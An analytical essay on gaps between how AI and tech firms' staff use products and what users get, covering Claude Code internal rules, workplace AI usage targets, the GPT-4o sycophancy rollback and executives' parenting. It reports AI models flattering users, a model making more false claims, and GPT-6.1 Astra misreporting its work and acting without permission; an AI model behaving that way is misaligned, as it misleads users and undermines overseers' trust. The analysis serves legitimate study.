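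The evidence favours a trial as the reason why the word limits and the rules on checking work and speaking up were limited to staff. There is too little evidence to decide whether the same is true of the honesty rule and the second agent. An auditor could learn more by asking when each staff-only rule began, what the A/B test found and when customers received the rule. A rule that had passed its test and was still internal a year later would be much harder to defend as a trial. If customers did have Capybara v8, a trial would explain why they lacked the honesty rule, but not why nobody told them about the false claims. Lange calls that failure to tell them a breach of candour.

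### Models that only staff can use

The leaked code also let Anthropic keep a list of models for staff only. The company could change the list, the default model and its extra instructions without releasing a new version of Claude Code. *Inside Claude Code* names one unreleased model mentioned in the files, Numbat. A few days before the leak, Fortune had obtained a draft blog post about Capybara, also known as Mythos. According to Nolan, the draft described the model as larger and more expensive than Opus, with unprecedented cybersecurity risks.

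Keeping such a model inside the company for a time doesn't imply that the public product works against its users. Staff with the newest model don't necessarily have the best one. Capybara v8's false-claims rate was roughly three quarters higher than the earlier version's, so an engineer who switched early may have got a more capable but less truthful assistant. Keeping a model internal would be more suspicious if the company had finished testing it, could afford to offer it and had no safety reason to withhold it.

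### Staff who prefer another company's tool

Microsoft sells its own programming assistant, GitHub Copilot, but in December 2025 it gave thousands of employees access to Claude Code. *Microsoft's unusual test*, from heise online, reports that software engineers were meant to use and compare both tools, and that Microsoft still described Copilot as its primary tool. By May 2026 the company was cancelling most of its Claude Code licences. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft pulls Claude Code licenses*, developers had come to prefer Claude Code to Copilot CLI, Copilot's command-line version.

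Rajesh Jha, head of the division that makes Windows and Outlook, told staff that Microsoft could work directly with GitHub to adapt Copilot to its own needs. Unnamed sources also cited the end of the financial year on 30 June, because fewer licences meant lower costs. Angelo (2026), in *Microsoft reports are exposing AI's real cost problem*, puts more weight on cost and suggests the tool may have become too popular. All three reports draw on The Verge, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

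This product gap was unusually informative for about six months, because engineers could use both tools and did not pay for either. But most of the staff in Jha's division build Windows, Outlook and Teams, and had no part in designing Copilot. They were informed customers, like the Californian doctors who gave birth. Their preference is good evidence that Claude Code suited them better, but weak evidence that Copilot serves some objective other than its users' welfare. Copilot CLI lacked some of Claude Code's features, and a product can have fewer features than a rival without exploiting anybody.

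The gap will shrink when the licences end, regardless of which tool the engineers prefer. Anthropic's models will remain available in Copilot CLI, so engineers who miss Claude Code will mostly miss the software around the model.

Amazon sold customers access to Claude Code through its cloud service while steering its own engineers towards Kiro, an Amazon tool that runs on Claude models. Slashdot's *Amazon Engineers Want Claude Code* (2026), summarising a Business Insider report, describes an internal forum thread in which about 1,500 employees endorsed formal adoption of Claude Code. Amazon said it had not explicitly banned Claude Code, but it applied stricter requirements to production work. One employee, whose comment Futurism also reported, expected customers to ask why they should trust a tool that Amazon had not approved for internal use.

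An auditor who looked only at usage would have misjudged what these engineers wanted. Amazon said about 70% of its software engineers had used Kiro at least once in January 2026, which might suggest that they liked it. The forum thread is better evidence of what some of them wanted, because they were publicly disagreeing with their employer and had little to gain by pretending. The thread can't show what share of engineers agreed, since people who join such threads are usually those who care most.

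### Why compulsory use reveals no preference

Some companies not only recommend a tool but also set targets for how much staff use AI. The Financial Times' *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores* reported in May 2026 that Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and had begun tracking their token use on internal leaderboards. Amazon told staff the figures would not affect their performance reviews, but several believed managers were watching anyway.

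These targets affect comparisons of how much designers and users rely on a product. Let *v* be what using the tool is worth to an employee, which is negative if the tool is a nuisance, and let *k* be what the employee expects to lose by not using it. The employee uses the tool if:

*v* + *k* > 0

Without pressure, *k* is zero and only people who find the tool worthwhile use it. Suppose that in a team of 100 developers, 50 find it worthwhile, 35 find it a slight nuisance and 15 can't stand it. Without a target, 50 use it. If a target makes *k* large enough to outweigh a slight nuisance, 85 do. In a second team of 100, only 20 find the tool worthwhile and 65 find it a slight nuisance, but the same target also produces 85 users. The auditor sees 85% usage in both teams and can't tell that the first likes the tool far more. The auditor learns only that 15 people in each team dislike the tool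 by more than *k*.

A usage figure would misrepresent the experience of an Amazon developer identified as Dina. In Bansal (2026), *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything*, Dina describes having to fix Kiro's faulty code or undo its changes and start again. Dina and many colleagues don't feel that Kiro makes them much faster, yet every week in which Dina used it and then repaired its work would count towards the 80% target.

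Counting tokens is even less informative, because staff can produce them without doing useful work. Amazon employees told the Financial Times that colleagues had set AI agents to perform unnecessary tasks to raise their scores. *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a leaderboard that a Meta employee built to rank about 85,000 workers. The leaderboard recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million per worker. Neither Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, nor Andrew Bosworth, its chief technology officer, was in the top 250, though executives have less reason than engineers to run programming agents all day. Uber also ranked teams by their use of AI tools, and Angelo reports that it spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months.

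Amazon later switched off one leaderboard, Kirorank. HCAMag's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'* quotes Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, as telling staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." Amazon said that a group of employees had built the leaderboard and that it was never an official tool. The company now tracks how many engineers regularly use AI to write useful code. This should discourage pointless tasks, but it still doesn't show whether engineers like the tools or use them because their managers expect it.

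Encouraging staff to use AI tools can be reasonable. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that most people won't change how they work without some incentive, although Luria thought Amazon's approach unhealthy. Someone who has never tried a tool also can't have an informed preference about it. An auditor should therefore look at what staff do after the pressure ends, when they have used the tool and are free to stop. Turning off Kirorank would not be enough to end that pressure, because Amazon's 80% target remained.

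### Rules about confidential data and job applications

Google's advice to staff and to the public about sharing confidential information with its chatbot, Bard, differed little or not at all, though a company can look hypocritical when it warns its own staff about a chatbot it sells. In June 2023, Reuters reported, in an article carried by TechCentral, that Google had told employees not to put confidential material into chatbots, including Bard. Google's public privacy notice also told users not to include "confidential or sensitive information" in their conversations with Bard.

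Google was also protecting its own secrets, so the rule is weak evidence of whether employees thought Bard was good for them personally. Samsung and Deutsche Bank had introduced safeguards on chatbots too, which suggests that ordinary business customers saw the same risk. An unnamed Microsoft executive told Reuters that they personally restricted their use of such programs. This is more relevant to an auditor because it was a private choice by someone at a company that sold a chatbot, although one executive is far too few to measure a gap.

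The gap between what Google told its staff and what it told the public may have been wider for computer code. Some of Reuters' sources said the company had told its engineers not to use code from chatbots directly, while Google said publicly that Bard could make undesired suggestions but still helped programmers. The two statements are compatible, but the instruction to engineers was much clearer. To decide whether users were worse informed, an auditor would have to compare that instruction with the warnings in Bard itself.

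Anthropic encouraged employees to use AI in their work but asked job applicants not to use AI assistants when applying, according to wording that Willison (2025) copied from its application form on 2 February 2025. 404 Media's *AI Company Asks Job Applicants Not to Use AI in Job Applications* found the rule for applicants in almost all of the company's nearly 150 advertised jobs. Anthropic said it wanted to learn about applicants' interest in the company and assess how well they communicated without AI.

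Anthropic relaxed the rule that July. Its *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) tells applicants to write a first draft themselves and then use Claude to refine it. They may also use Claude to prepare for interviews, but not during live interviews or take-home tests unless Anthropic says they can. Anthropic says its own staff use Claude to write job descriptions, develop interview questions and draft messages to candidates. Burleigh (2025), in *$61.5 billion tech giant Anthropic has made a major hiring U-turn*, suggests that fairness to candidates, the difficulty of enforcing a ban and a wish to get candidates using the product may all have contributed to the change.

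This is a gap between what a company allows its staff and what it allows others, but it has little to do with users' welfare. Anthropic wanted to find out what applicants could do alone, just as a maths teacher who thinks calculators are excellent may still ban them from an exam. The original rule does suggest that Anthropic's recruiters preferred to read an applicant's own writing rather than text that Claude had helped to produce, and other people who receive AI-assisted letters might feel the same way.

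## Staff judgement against user clicks: the GPT-4o case

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users had liked the update in a trial, but some of OpenAI's own testers had doubts about it. It made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that the model flattered and agreed with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

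The case shows what can happen when a company follows usage figures that conflict with insiders' judgement. It doesn't show a self-other gap. The testers were giving a professional opinion of a model meant for the public, and nobody measured which version they used in private, so *D* is unknown.

### How the update rewarded flattery

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains its chat models. A model first learns from examples of good answers, then goes through reinforcement learning. It writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

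The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks about a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight *w*, the total scores are:

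- candid answer: 0.8 + 0.4*w*
- flattering answer: 0.6 + 0.9*w*

The flattering answer wins once *w* is above 0.4, even if no engineer wanted the model to flatter anyone.

### What the testers said

OpenAI checked the update in several ways before releasing it:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
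| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | How the model felt to experienced staff | Some said it felt slightly off |

None of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations tracked sycophancy. The company considered holding the update back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", but released it because of positive signals from users. It later said this was the wrong call.

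The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that engineers made many candidate versions and tested a handful on users. Users preferred the answers from the winning version, which staff came to call HH, and it made them more likely to return each day. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said HH felt off because it pushed too hard to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

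The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. According to OpenAI, staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing, where some experts were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. OpenAI has an interest in describing the warning as vague, and employees may remember it as clearer than it was. The dated messages in the channel would probably show how specific it was.

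The testers may also look more reliable in hindsight than they are, because their doubts became public only after the launch went wrong. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, and there seem to be no published figures on how often testers had doubts about harmless ones. If they thought half of all candidates felt slightly off, their remark about HH would be weak evidence of a problem. An auditor would need their comments on every update, including the harmless ones.

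### The rollback

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. When one mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

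The company then changed its launch review, promising to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was staff judgement and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and consider letting volunteers try some models early. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

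The version that OpenAI restored, known as GG, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic and annoying, and GG was one of those updates. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

A bad metric is enough to explain the launch of HH. In Lange's terms, misreading users' ratings was a failure of competence, and would have come closer to disloyalty only if OpenAI had kept relying on the ratings without correction. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

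Restoring GG is harder to judge. OpenAI's leaders knew that it flattered people, but its better maths and coding also benefited users. The company had a motive to care about usage, as by April 2025 the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure. That October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A company can pursue that goal by making a better product or a more flattering one, so the target alone doesn't show that OpenAI put usage before users' welfare.

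### Why more use can mean less benefit

An OpenAI spokesperson told the Times that the company pays attention to whether people return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. This is the revealed-preference assumption, and in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan show how it can fail. They model a user as two selves. After each post or video, an impulsive self may carry on automatically. If it doesn't, a reflective self decides whether to stay. The model has four main quantities:

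- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self.
- *W* is what the same time would be worth elsewhere.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item triggers the impulse to continue.

A visit has two phases. At first the reflective self wants to be there and gains *v* − *W* from each item. This lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. Then the reflective self has had enough, but the user stays for as long as the impulse lasts, which is another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. Each of these wastes time worth *W*. Adding the phases gives:

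value of a visit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

length of a visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

If the value would be negative, the user stays away. The paper is about feeds, but a chatbot's replies can take the place of posts. The figures below are invented, with *v* = 1.5 and *W* = 1:

| Version of the chatbot | *p* | *q* | Replies per visit | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
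| Original | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Holds the user's considered interest longer | 0 | 0.83 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Harder to stop using | 0.50 | 0.80 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Much harder to stop using | 0.70 | 0.80 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| Harder still | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third versions would score the same in an A/B test that counted replies, although one is worth twice as much to the user as the other. If the company keeps raising *p*, visits get longer until *p* reaches about 0.71, where a visit is worth nothing to the user. Above that, the user quits. Kleinberg and his co-authors prove that whenever only *p* changes, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with no benefit.

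Some changes make a product both better and harder to stop using. Suppose a friendlier tone raises *p* and also makes each reply more valuable, so that *v* = 1.5 + 0.8*p*. The value of a visit peaks at 3.5 when *p* is 0.5, with six replies per visit. Engagement peaks when *p* is about 0.86, with about 11 replies per visit, but the total value to the user is then zero. Some friendliness is good for users in this example, but a company that maximized engagement would add too much.

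The model fits long sessions better than it fits HH. In the model, a user's reflective self decides whether to visit and correctly predicts what the visit will be worth, so a user who keeps returning must be getting some benefit. A thumbs-up is also a judgement of an answer rather than a failure to stop. If HH won higher ratings and more daily visits while serving users worse, users must have misjudged its answers. That is plausible because praise is a credence good. Someone told that their business plan is brilliant often can't tell whether it is.

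### Do people prefer a flattering model?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how flattery affects people's judgement. They first measured how often 11 models, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, endorsed users' actions. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time across 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum, each describing a personal dispute in which other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

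The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit readers had found them at fault, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o over eight rounds. According to a 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, one version was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

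These are the differences between people who received the flattering replies and those who received the critical ones, in one of the imagined-dispute experiments and the live one:

| Participants' answers | Imagined dispute | Live conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +9% | +9% |
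| Likelihood of using the model again | +13% | +13% |

People preferred the flattering model and trusted it more, though it made them less willing to repair their relationships. In the other imagined-dispute experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI system. Participants rated the reply lower when they were told it came from an AI, but flattery influenced their judgement just as much as when they were told it came from a person.

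This evidence has two limits. First, the experiments had no neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the preference for flattery may be a dislike of being condemned, and the results don't show how a flattering model compares with a balanced one. Second, the real conflicts were ambiguous, and each model took its assigned side regardless of who was right, so some participants who became surer of themselves may have had good reason to be. The imagined disputes are better evidence of harm, because independent readers had already judged the person whose role participants took to be in the wrong.

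Many participants called the flattering model "objective", "fair" or "honest". According to the preprint, such remarks were about equally common with both versions, which suggests that people often failed to notice the flattery. This could help explain why HH did well in an A/B test and badly in public. Flattery may please people until it becomes obvious, as it did when users began sharing absurd examples. The users who complained loudest may also have differed from those in the test.

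### What people say they want from a feed

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) directly compared engagement with users' stated wishes. They recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then read these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

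Overall, users wanted the tweets from the engagement-based feed slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. The engagement-based feed contained tweets that expressed more anger, and it left people feeling worse about their political opponents. Twitter's own experiments had found that this ranking made people spend more time on the site. Engagement was therefore a poor guide to which political tweets people said they wanted, though it was a tolerable guide for most tweets.

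Following users' stated wishes also has drawbacks. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's stated preferences, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it left out tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. A real platform could choose from far more than 20 tweets and might do better.

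A later study of the same site, now called X, found that its feed amplified engaging posts that were misaligned with many users' own values, particularly Democrats'. The paper, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, suggests that people reply to posts they object to, and the algorithm then shows them more such posts. The researchers haven't yet tested this explanation causally.

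OpenAI's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were closer to a stated wish than to a click, but they still favoured flattery. Asking people what they think of an answer helps only if they are in a position to judge it. It would be better to ask them later. For example, users who got a chatbot's advice about a quarrel could rate it a month afterwards.

### The objection from paternalism

If users like a model and staff don't, it isn't obvious why the staff's view should prevail. OpenAI describes its testers as experienced model designers and says their work involves "judgment and taste". They are a small group whose lives differ from those of most users. Someone who lives alone can reasonably enjoy a warm conversation with the model in the evening, whether or not a designer approves.

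Many users did value GPT-4o. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 as the default in August 2025, some protested that the new model was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend. By mid-October Altman was ready to accommodate them, and customers could choose a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". OpenAI had already acknowledged in its first statement on the April update that a single default can't suit 500 million weekly users. If people know that a model flatters them and still want it, the staff's dislike of it is not a reason to take it away.

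This objection is a weaker defence of the April launch. HH was available for less than a week, so people who missed GPT-4o in August were mostly missing other versions. Tone can also be separated from flattery. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, some replies sounded like a close friend and others like a machine. The friendly tone did not significantly affect whether participants thought they were right or wanted to make amends, but endorsing them had a large effect. A company could therefore keep the warmth people miss without telling them they are right when they are wrong. Users' preferences should decide the tone, but a person who asks whether a plan is sound usually wants a true answer.

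OpenAI says its testers were worried mainly about tone and style, where their taste has the least authority. Their unease was a good reason to test for sycophancy before the launch, but not to overrule users permanently. Staff can also miss faults that users notice, as Anthropic's staff apparently did when they tested the word limits for Claude Code.

A vulnerable minority of users complicates the choice of a default. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Three of those people died. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Neither figure measures how many of these crises the chatbot caused. Still, a company could reasonably choose a less flattering default to protect a few people, even if most users would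 enjoy a more flattering one safely. Letting adults opt in to the more flattering version respects their choice, but the people most at risk may be the most likely to choose it.

### The model that OpenAI shelved in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of what its staff had found in testing. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company had planned to release the model in October, in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

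Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had also become worse in two ways. It was more deceptive, and didn't always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

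This decision fits OpenAI's 2025 promise to let bad behaviour block a launch, and the company gave up a more capable product to keep it. But the choice was easier than the one about HH. Alignment tests had measured the decline, so nobody had to rely on a feeling that something was off. Protecting users was also in OpenAI's commercial interest, because they would object once they found out that an agent had exceeded its instructions and misreported its work. The promise will be harder to keep when users love a model, the measurements look good and only the testers object.

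An auditor could also ask whether OpenAI's engineers kept using GPT-6.1 Astra for their own work after the company decided not to release it. If they did, the auditor should find out whether they let it act without permission or added safeguards that customers would not have had.

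## What technology executives do at home and what AI workers tell their families

The OpenAI testers who had doubts about GPT-4o were judging a product for strangers, but technology executives also decide what their own children may use, and several have discussed this in interviews or in court. Journalists often present such remarks as a sign that the makers know better than to give their products to their own families. *Tech leaders are shielding their children* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, Fortune, August 2026) collects many of these remarks. *科技大佬分享育儿经* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider round-up, gives dates for some of the older ones. *YouTube VP Says 5-6 Hours Daily 'Very Good' For His Kids* (Clough, 2026) reports what Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube vice-president, told a court in Los Angeles.

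| Executive | Date | What they said about their children |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Spiegel, Snap | 2018 | A seven-year-old gets at most an hour and a half of screens a week |
| Peter Thiel, early Facebook investor | June 2024 | Two children, aged three and five, get about an hour and a half of screens a week |
| Adam Mosseri, Instagram | 2025 | Weekend screen time starts at zero, and homework earns up to 90 minutes |
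| Neal Mohan, YouTube | December 2025 | Limits on YouTube and other media, stricter on weekdays |
| Cristos Goodrow, YouTube | February 2026 | Has let them watch five to six hours a day, which was "very good" for them |
| Evan Spiegel, Snap | June 2026 | Almost no screens for a two-year-old, while the oldest, who is 15, uses Snapchat |

The first and last rows are probably about the same boy, since Spiegel's seven-year-old in 2018 would have been about 15 in 2026. The family seems to have relaxed the rule as he grew up. In 2025 Spiegel's wife, Miranda Kerr, said the boy could not keep a phone or computer in his bedroom after 9.30 at night.

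### Limits on screens and limits on a product

Only Mohan, Goodrow and Spiegel in the table mentioned their own company's product, and all three have children who use it. Thiel and Mosseri limit screens in general, which affects films and video games as much as Instagram. A manager at YouTube would have to do something like allow Netflix but forbid YouTube to show a self-other gap for YouTube.

Some widely repeated remarks by technology executives are about other companies' products. According to a New York Times article by David Streitfeld, quoted in NextDraft's *You Will Submit*, Apple's Tim Cook would not let a nephew join a social network. Apple doesn't run one. The same article quotes Google's Sundar Pichai as saying in 2018 that his 11-year-old had no phone and could not easily watch television. Pichai has also described using Google Lens, the company's image-recognition tool, to help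 with a child's maths homework. A parent can restrict phones and still be happy to use the company's own AI product with a child.

Parents in Palo Alto who want most technology out of classrooms are an even weaker example of people avoiding their own products. *Silicon Valley Parents are Leading a Backlash against Tech in the Classroom* (Brumer, 2026) describes a school board meeting where technology workers spoke alongside Tilli Bannett, who invests in technology companies. Bannett asked the district, as a customer would, for evidence that the technology it had bought for classrooms works.

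YouTube co-founder Steve Chen made a more useful remark in a 2025 talk at Stanford. He said he would not want children to watch only short videos, which he linked to shorter attention spans, and suggested limiting them to videos longer than 15 minutes. YouTube offers many shorter videos. Because Chen named a format and a reason, an auditor could ask what YouTube has found in its own research on short videos and attention.

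### What other parents do

A strict rule in an executive's home is evidence of a gap only if comparable parents are less strict. McClain, Sidoti and colleagues (2025), in *How Parents Manage Screen Time for Kids*, surveyed 3,054 American parents of children aged 12 or younger for the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. Their figures give *U*, the share of other people's children who use each product. If every executive at a company kept their young children off its product, *D* would be zero and the gap would be −*U*:

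| Product | Children who use it, according to their parents (*U*) | Widest possible negative gap |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 85% | −85 points |
| AI chatbots (ages 5 to 12 only) | About 10% | About −10 points |
| Snapchat | 8% | −8 points |
| Instagram | 5% | −5 points |

An Instagram executive whose ten-year-old isn't on Instagram is therefore doing what almost every other parent does. The executive is also following the rules of Meta, Instagram's owner, which require users to be at least 13. YouTube is the only product in the table that young children use widely enough for a large negative gap to be possible, and both YouTube executives on record let their children watch it. The survey doesn't cover teenagers, so it can't show whether Spiegel's 15-year-old is typical.

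Many other parents also share the executives' reasons. Eight in ten of the parents surveyed thought social media did their child more harm than good, and they reached that view without access to any company's internal research. More than 80% at every income level called managing screen time a priority. Mohan told Time that his family was "not perfect by any stretch", and 42% of the surveyed parents said they could do better.

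Parents may also exaggerate how strict they are. In the survey, 39% thought they were stricter about screens than other parents they knew, and 26% thought they were less strict. Executives interviewed by magazines have at least as much reason to sound careful.

No one seems to have published a survey that compares parents who work on a product with similar parents who don't. New America's *Lost Connections* (2018) comes closest. It describes an online survey of 907 parents of children up to the age of eight in and around Silicon Valley, in San Francisco, San Mateo and Santa Clara counties, but the survey did not single out parents who work in technology. Parents with lower incomes and Hispanic parents were the most likely to believe strongly that young children should develop other skills before being exposed to technology. These parents were probably the least likely to be running technology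 companies, which suggests that inside knowledge is not the main source of such caution.

### Wealth and childcare

Executives can also afford alternatives to a screen. Suppose a nurse and an executive both think an hour of videos slightly harms a toddler. The nurse is alone with the child and has to cook, so she or he puts on a video. The executive's nanny takes the child to the park. The parents act differently even though they have the same opinion of the videos.

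Even strict executives turn to screens when they have few alternatives. Mosseri drops the rules on aeroplanes, and Spiegel's two-year-old, who hates haircuts, watches tractor videos during them. McClain and colleagues found that parents with lower incomes were more likely than others to let a child use a smartphone to calm down, to learn or to avoid feeling left out. Of their children, 31% had their own smartphone, compared with 16% of children in high-income families. Anyone who compared executives with all parents would therefore mistake part of this income difference for an effect of inside knowledge. Surgeons and lawyers who live in the same towns would be a better comparison group.

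### How journalists choose their examples

Suppose that 1,000 technology executives have young children, and that 10% of them allow less than two hours of screen time a week, the same share as among other wealthy parents. A journalist could still name 100 strict executives, even though executives as a group are no more likely to be strict. Readers would need to know how many executives the journalist left out.

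Articles about technology executives who limit their children's screen time have featured the same few people for years. The blog thatdigitaldad traces the story to a 2011 New York Times article about a Waldorf school in Los Altos, California, whose classrooms had chalkboards and knitting needles. About three quarters of the pupils had parents at companies such as Google, Apple and Yahoo. The blog also describes a recent version in which Thiel and Spiegel limit screen time to 90 minutes a week. Spiegel announced that limit in 2018, for a boy who now uses Snapchat. *Peter Thiel and other tech billionaires are publicly shielding their children* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) appeared in Fortune in much the same form in February and August, with another version in July. All three begin with a 2010 remark by Steve Jobs.

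An educational consultant with an office near Google, Facebook and Apple gives a different picture in the Daily Herald's *In the how-much-screen-time debate*, an essay from several years ago. The consultant had worked with more than a thousand local pupils and concluded that it was a fallacy that most technology workers want their children to live without screens. Instagram's director of analytics had daughters aged 16 and 18 who both had smartphones and regularly used apps. The product manager of Messenger Kids, Facebook's messaging app for children, exchanged messages from work with a ten- or eleven-year-old. The local Waldorf school had fewer than 400 pupils, in an area with more than 15,000. The consultant chose these examples too, and wanted to reassure parents who felt judged, so the essay can't measure a gap either. But it shows that a writer could easily find enough technology workers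 whose children use the products to fill an article.

### Sam Altman and the chatbot as a best friend

OpenAI's Sam Altman seems to have used a chatbot heavily as a parent while warning against chatbots for children. He has said he can't imagine working out how to look after a newborn without ChatGPT, and has asked it why a baby of a certain age wasn't crawling yet. But at a Senate hearing that Fortune (2025) covered on 8 May 2025, he agreed that he would not want an AI bot to be his child's best friend.

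The question was leading. In Coconote's machine-made transcript, a senator congratulates Altman on becoming a father and then says, "I don't think you want" the child's best friend to be an AI bot. Altman replied "I do not", according to Windows Central. Any other reply would have been uncomfortable. His son was a baby at the time, so Altman was not describing anything the family had done.

Altman's two statements are also about different uses. A father who asks ChatGPT about crawling is using it as a reference book, and nothing Altman told the Senate suggests he would keep a ten-year-old from doing the same. His Senate answer would matter more to an auditor if OpenAI encouraged children to treat ChatGPT as a friend. Some adults did say they had lost a friend when the company replaced GPT-4o. An auditor could ask how the version for teenagers responds to a lonely 14-year-old who wants to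 talk every evening, and whether OpenAI's staff would accept that for their own children.

### Character.AI's chief executive and his daughter

Karandeep Anand runs Character.AI, which lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. He appears at first to choose the same product for his family that he offers to users. CNN (2025) reported in July that Anand and his five-year-old daughter used it together after school so that she could tell her favourite characters about her day. A few months later, Anand told TIME that the girl, by then six, was an avid user.

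However, Character.AI doesn't allow children under 13. Anand's daughter uses it through her father's account, with supervision. In the autumn of 2025 the company announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Under these rules there is a positive gap, because an executive's child has something the company denies to other people's children. The actual difference was smaller, at least in July, because the company did not ask users for proof of their age.

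Anand's supervision makes it hard to learn much from his daughter's use of Character.AI. Talking to an invented librarian with her father beside her is a very different experience from a teenager using the same software alone in a bedroom. Her use is some evidence that Anand believes in the product, but hardly evidence about the effects of using it alone. The families suing Character.AI include that of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after becoming obsessed with one of its chatbots. Anand told TIME that the long-term effects of talking to chatbots could be unhealthy or were not fully understood.

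Anand also used his daughter as a guide to what other children would like. Her enthusiasm for the app's audio and video features gave him the confidence to build the company's products for minors around those features. A designer who relies on their own child's reactions may misjudge how other children will respond.

### AI raters who warn their families

The clearest reports of AI workers advising their families against AI come from workers far below the executives. In November 2025 the Guardian published interviews with a dozen AI raters, who check the answers of chatbots and other AI systems for accuracy. They had worked on models including Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Some urged friends and relatives not to use generative AI at all, while others taught them to use it cautiously.

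Their reasons came from what they saw at work. One rater, Krista Pawloski, had to decide whether social media posts were racist, and nearly approved one because she did not recognise a slur in it. She wondered how many similar mistakes she had missed, and does not allow her daughter to use ChatGPT. Another rater, who assessed the AI summaries in Google's search results, had to judge answers to medical questions without medical training, and saw colleagues do so uncritically. She forbids her ten-year-old to use chatbots.

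Raters shape AI products only slightly. Companies use raters' judgements to train or evaluate models, but raters don't choose which model to release, what it does by default or how the company measures success. They usually don't see data on how customers use the product. Their warnings are therefore better evidence about how well models are checked than about the company's objective. A model can give wrong medical answers because the company rushed or because the problem is hard, even if nobody wanted to keep users talking.

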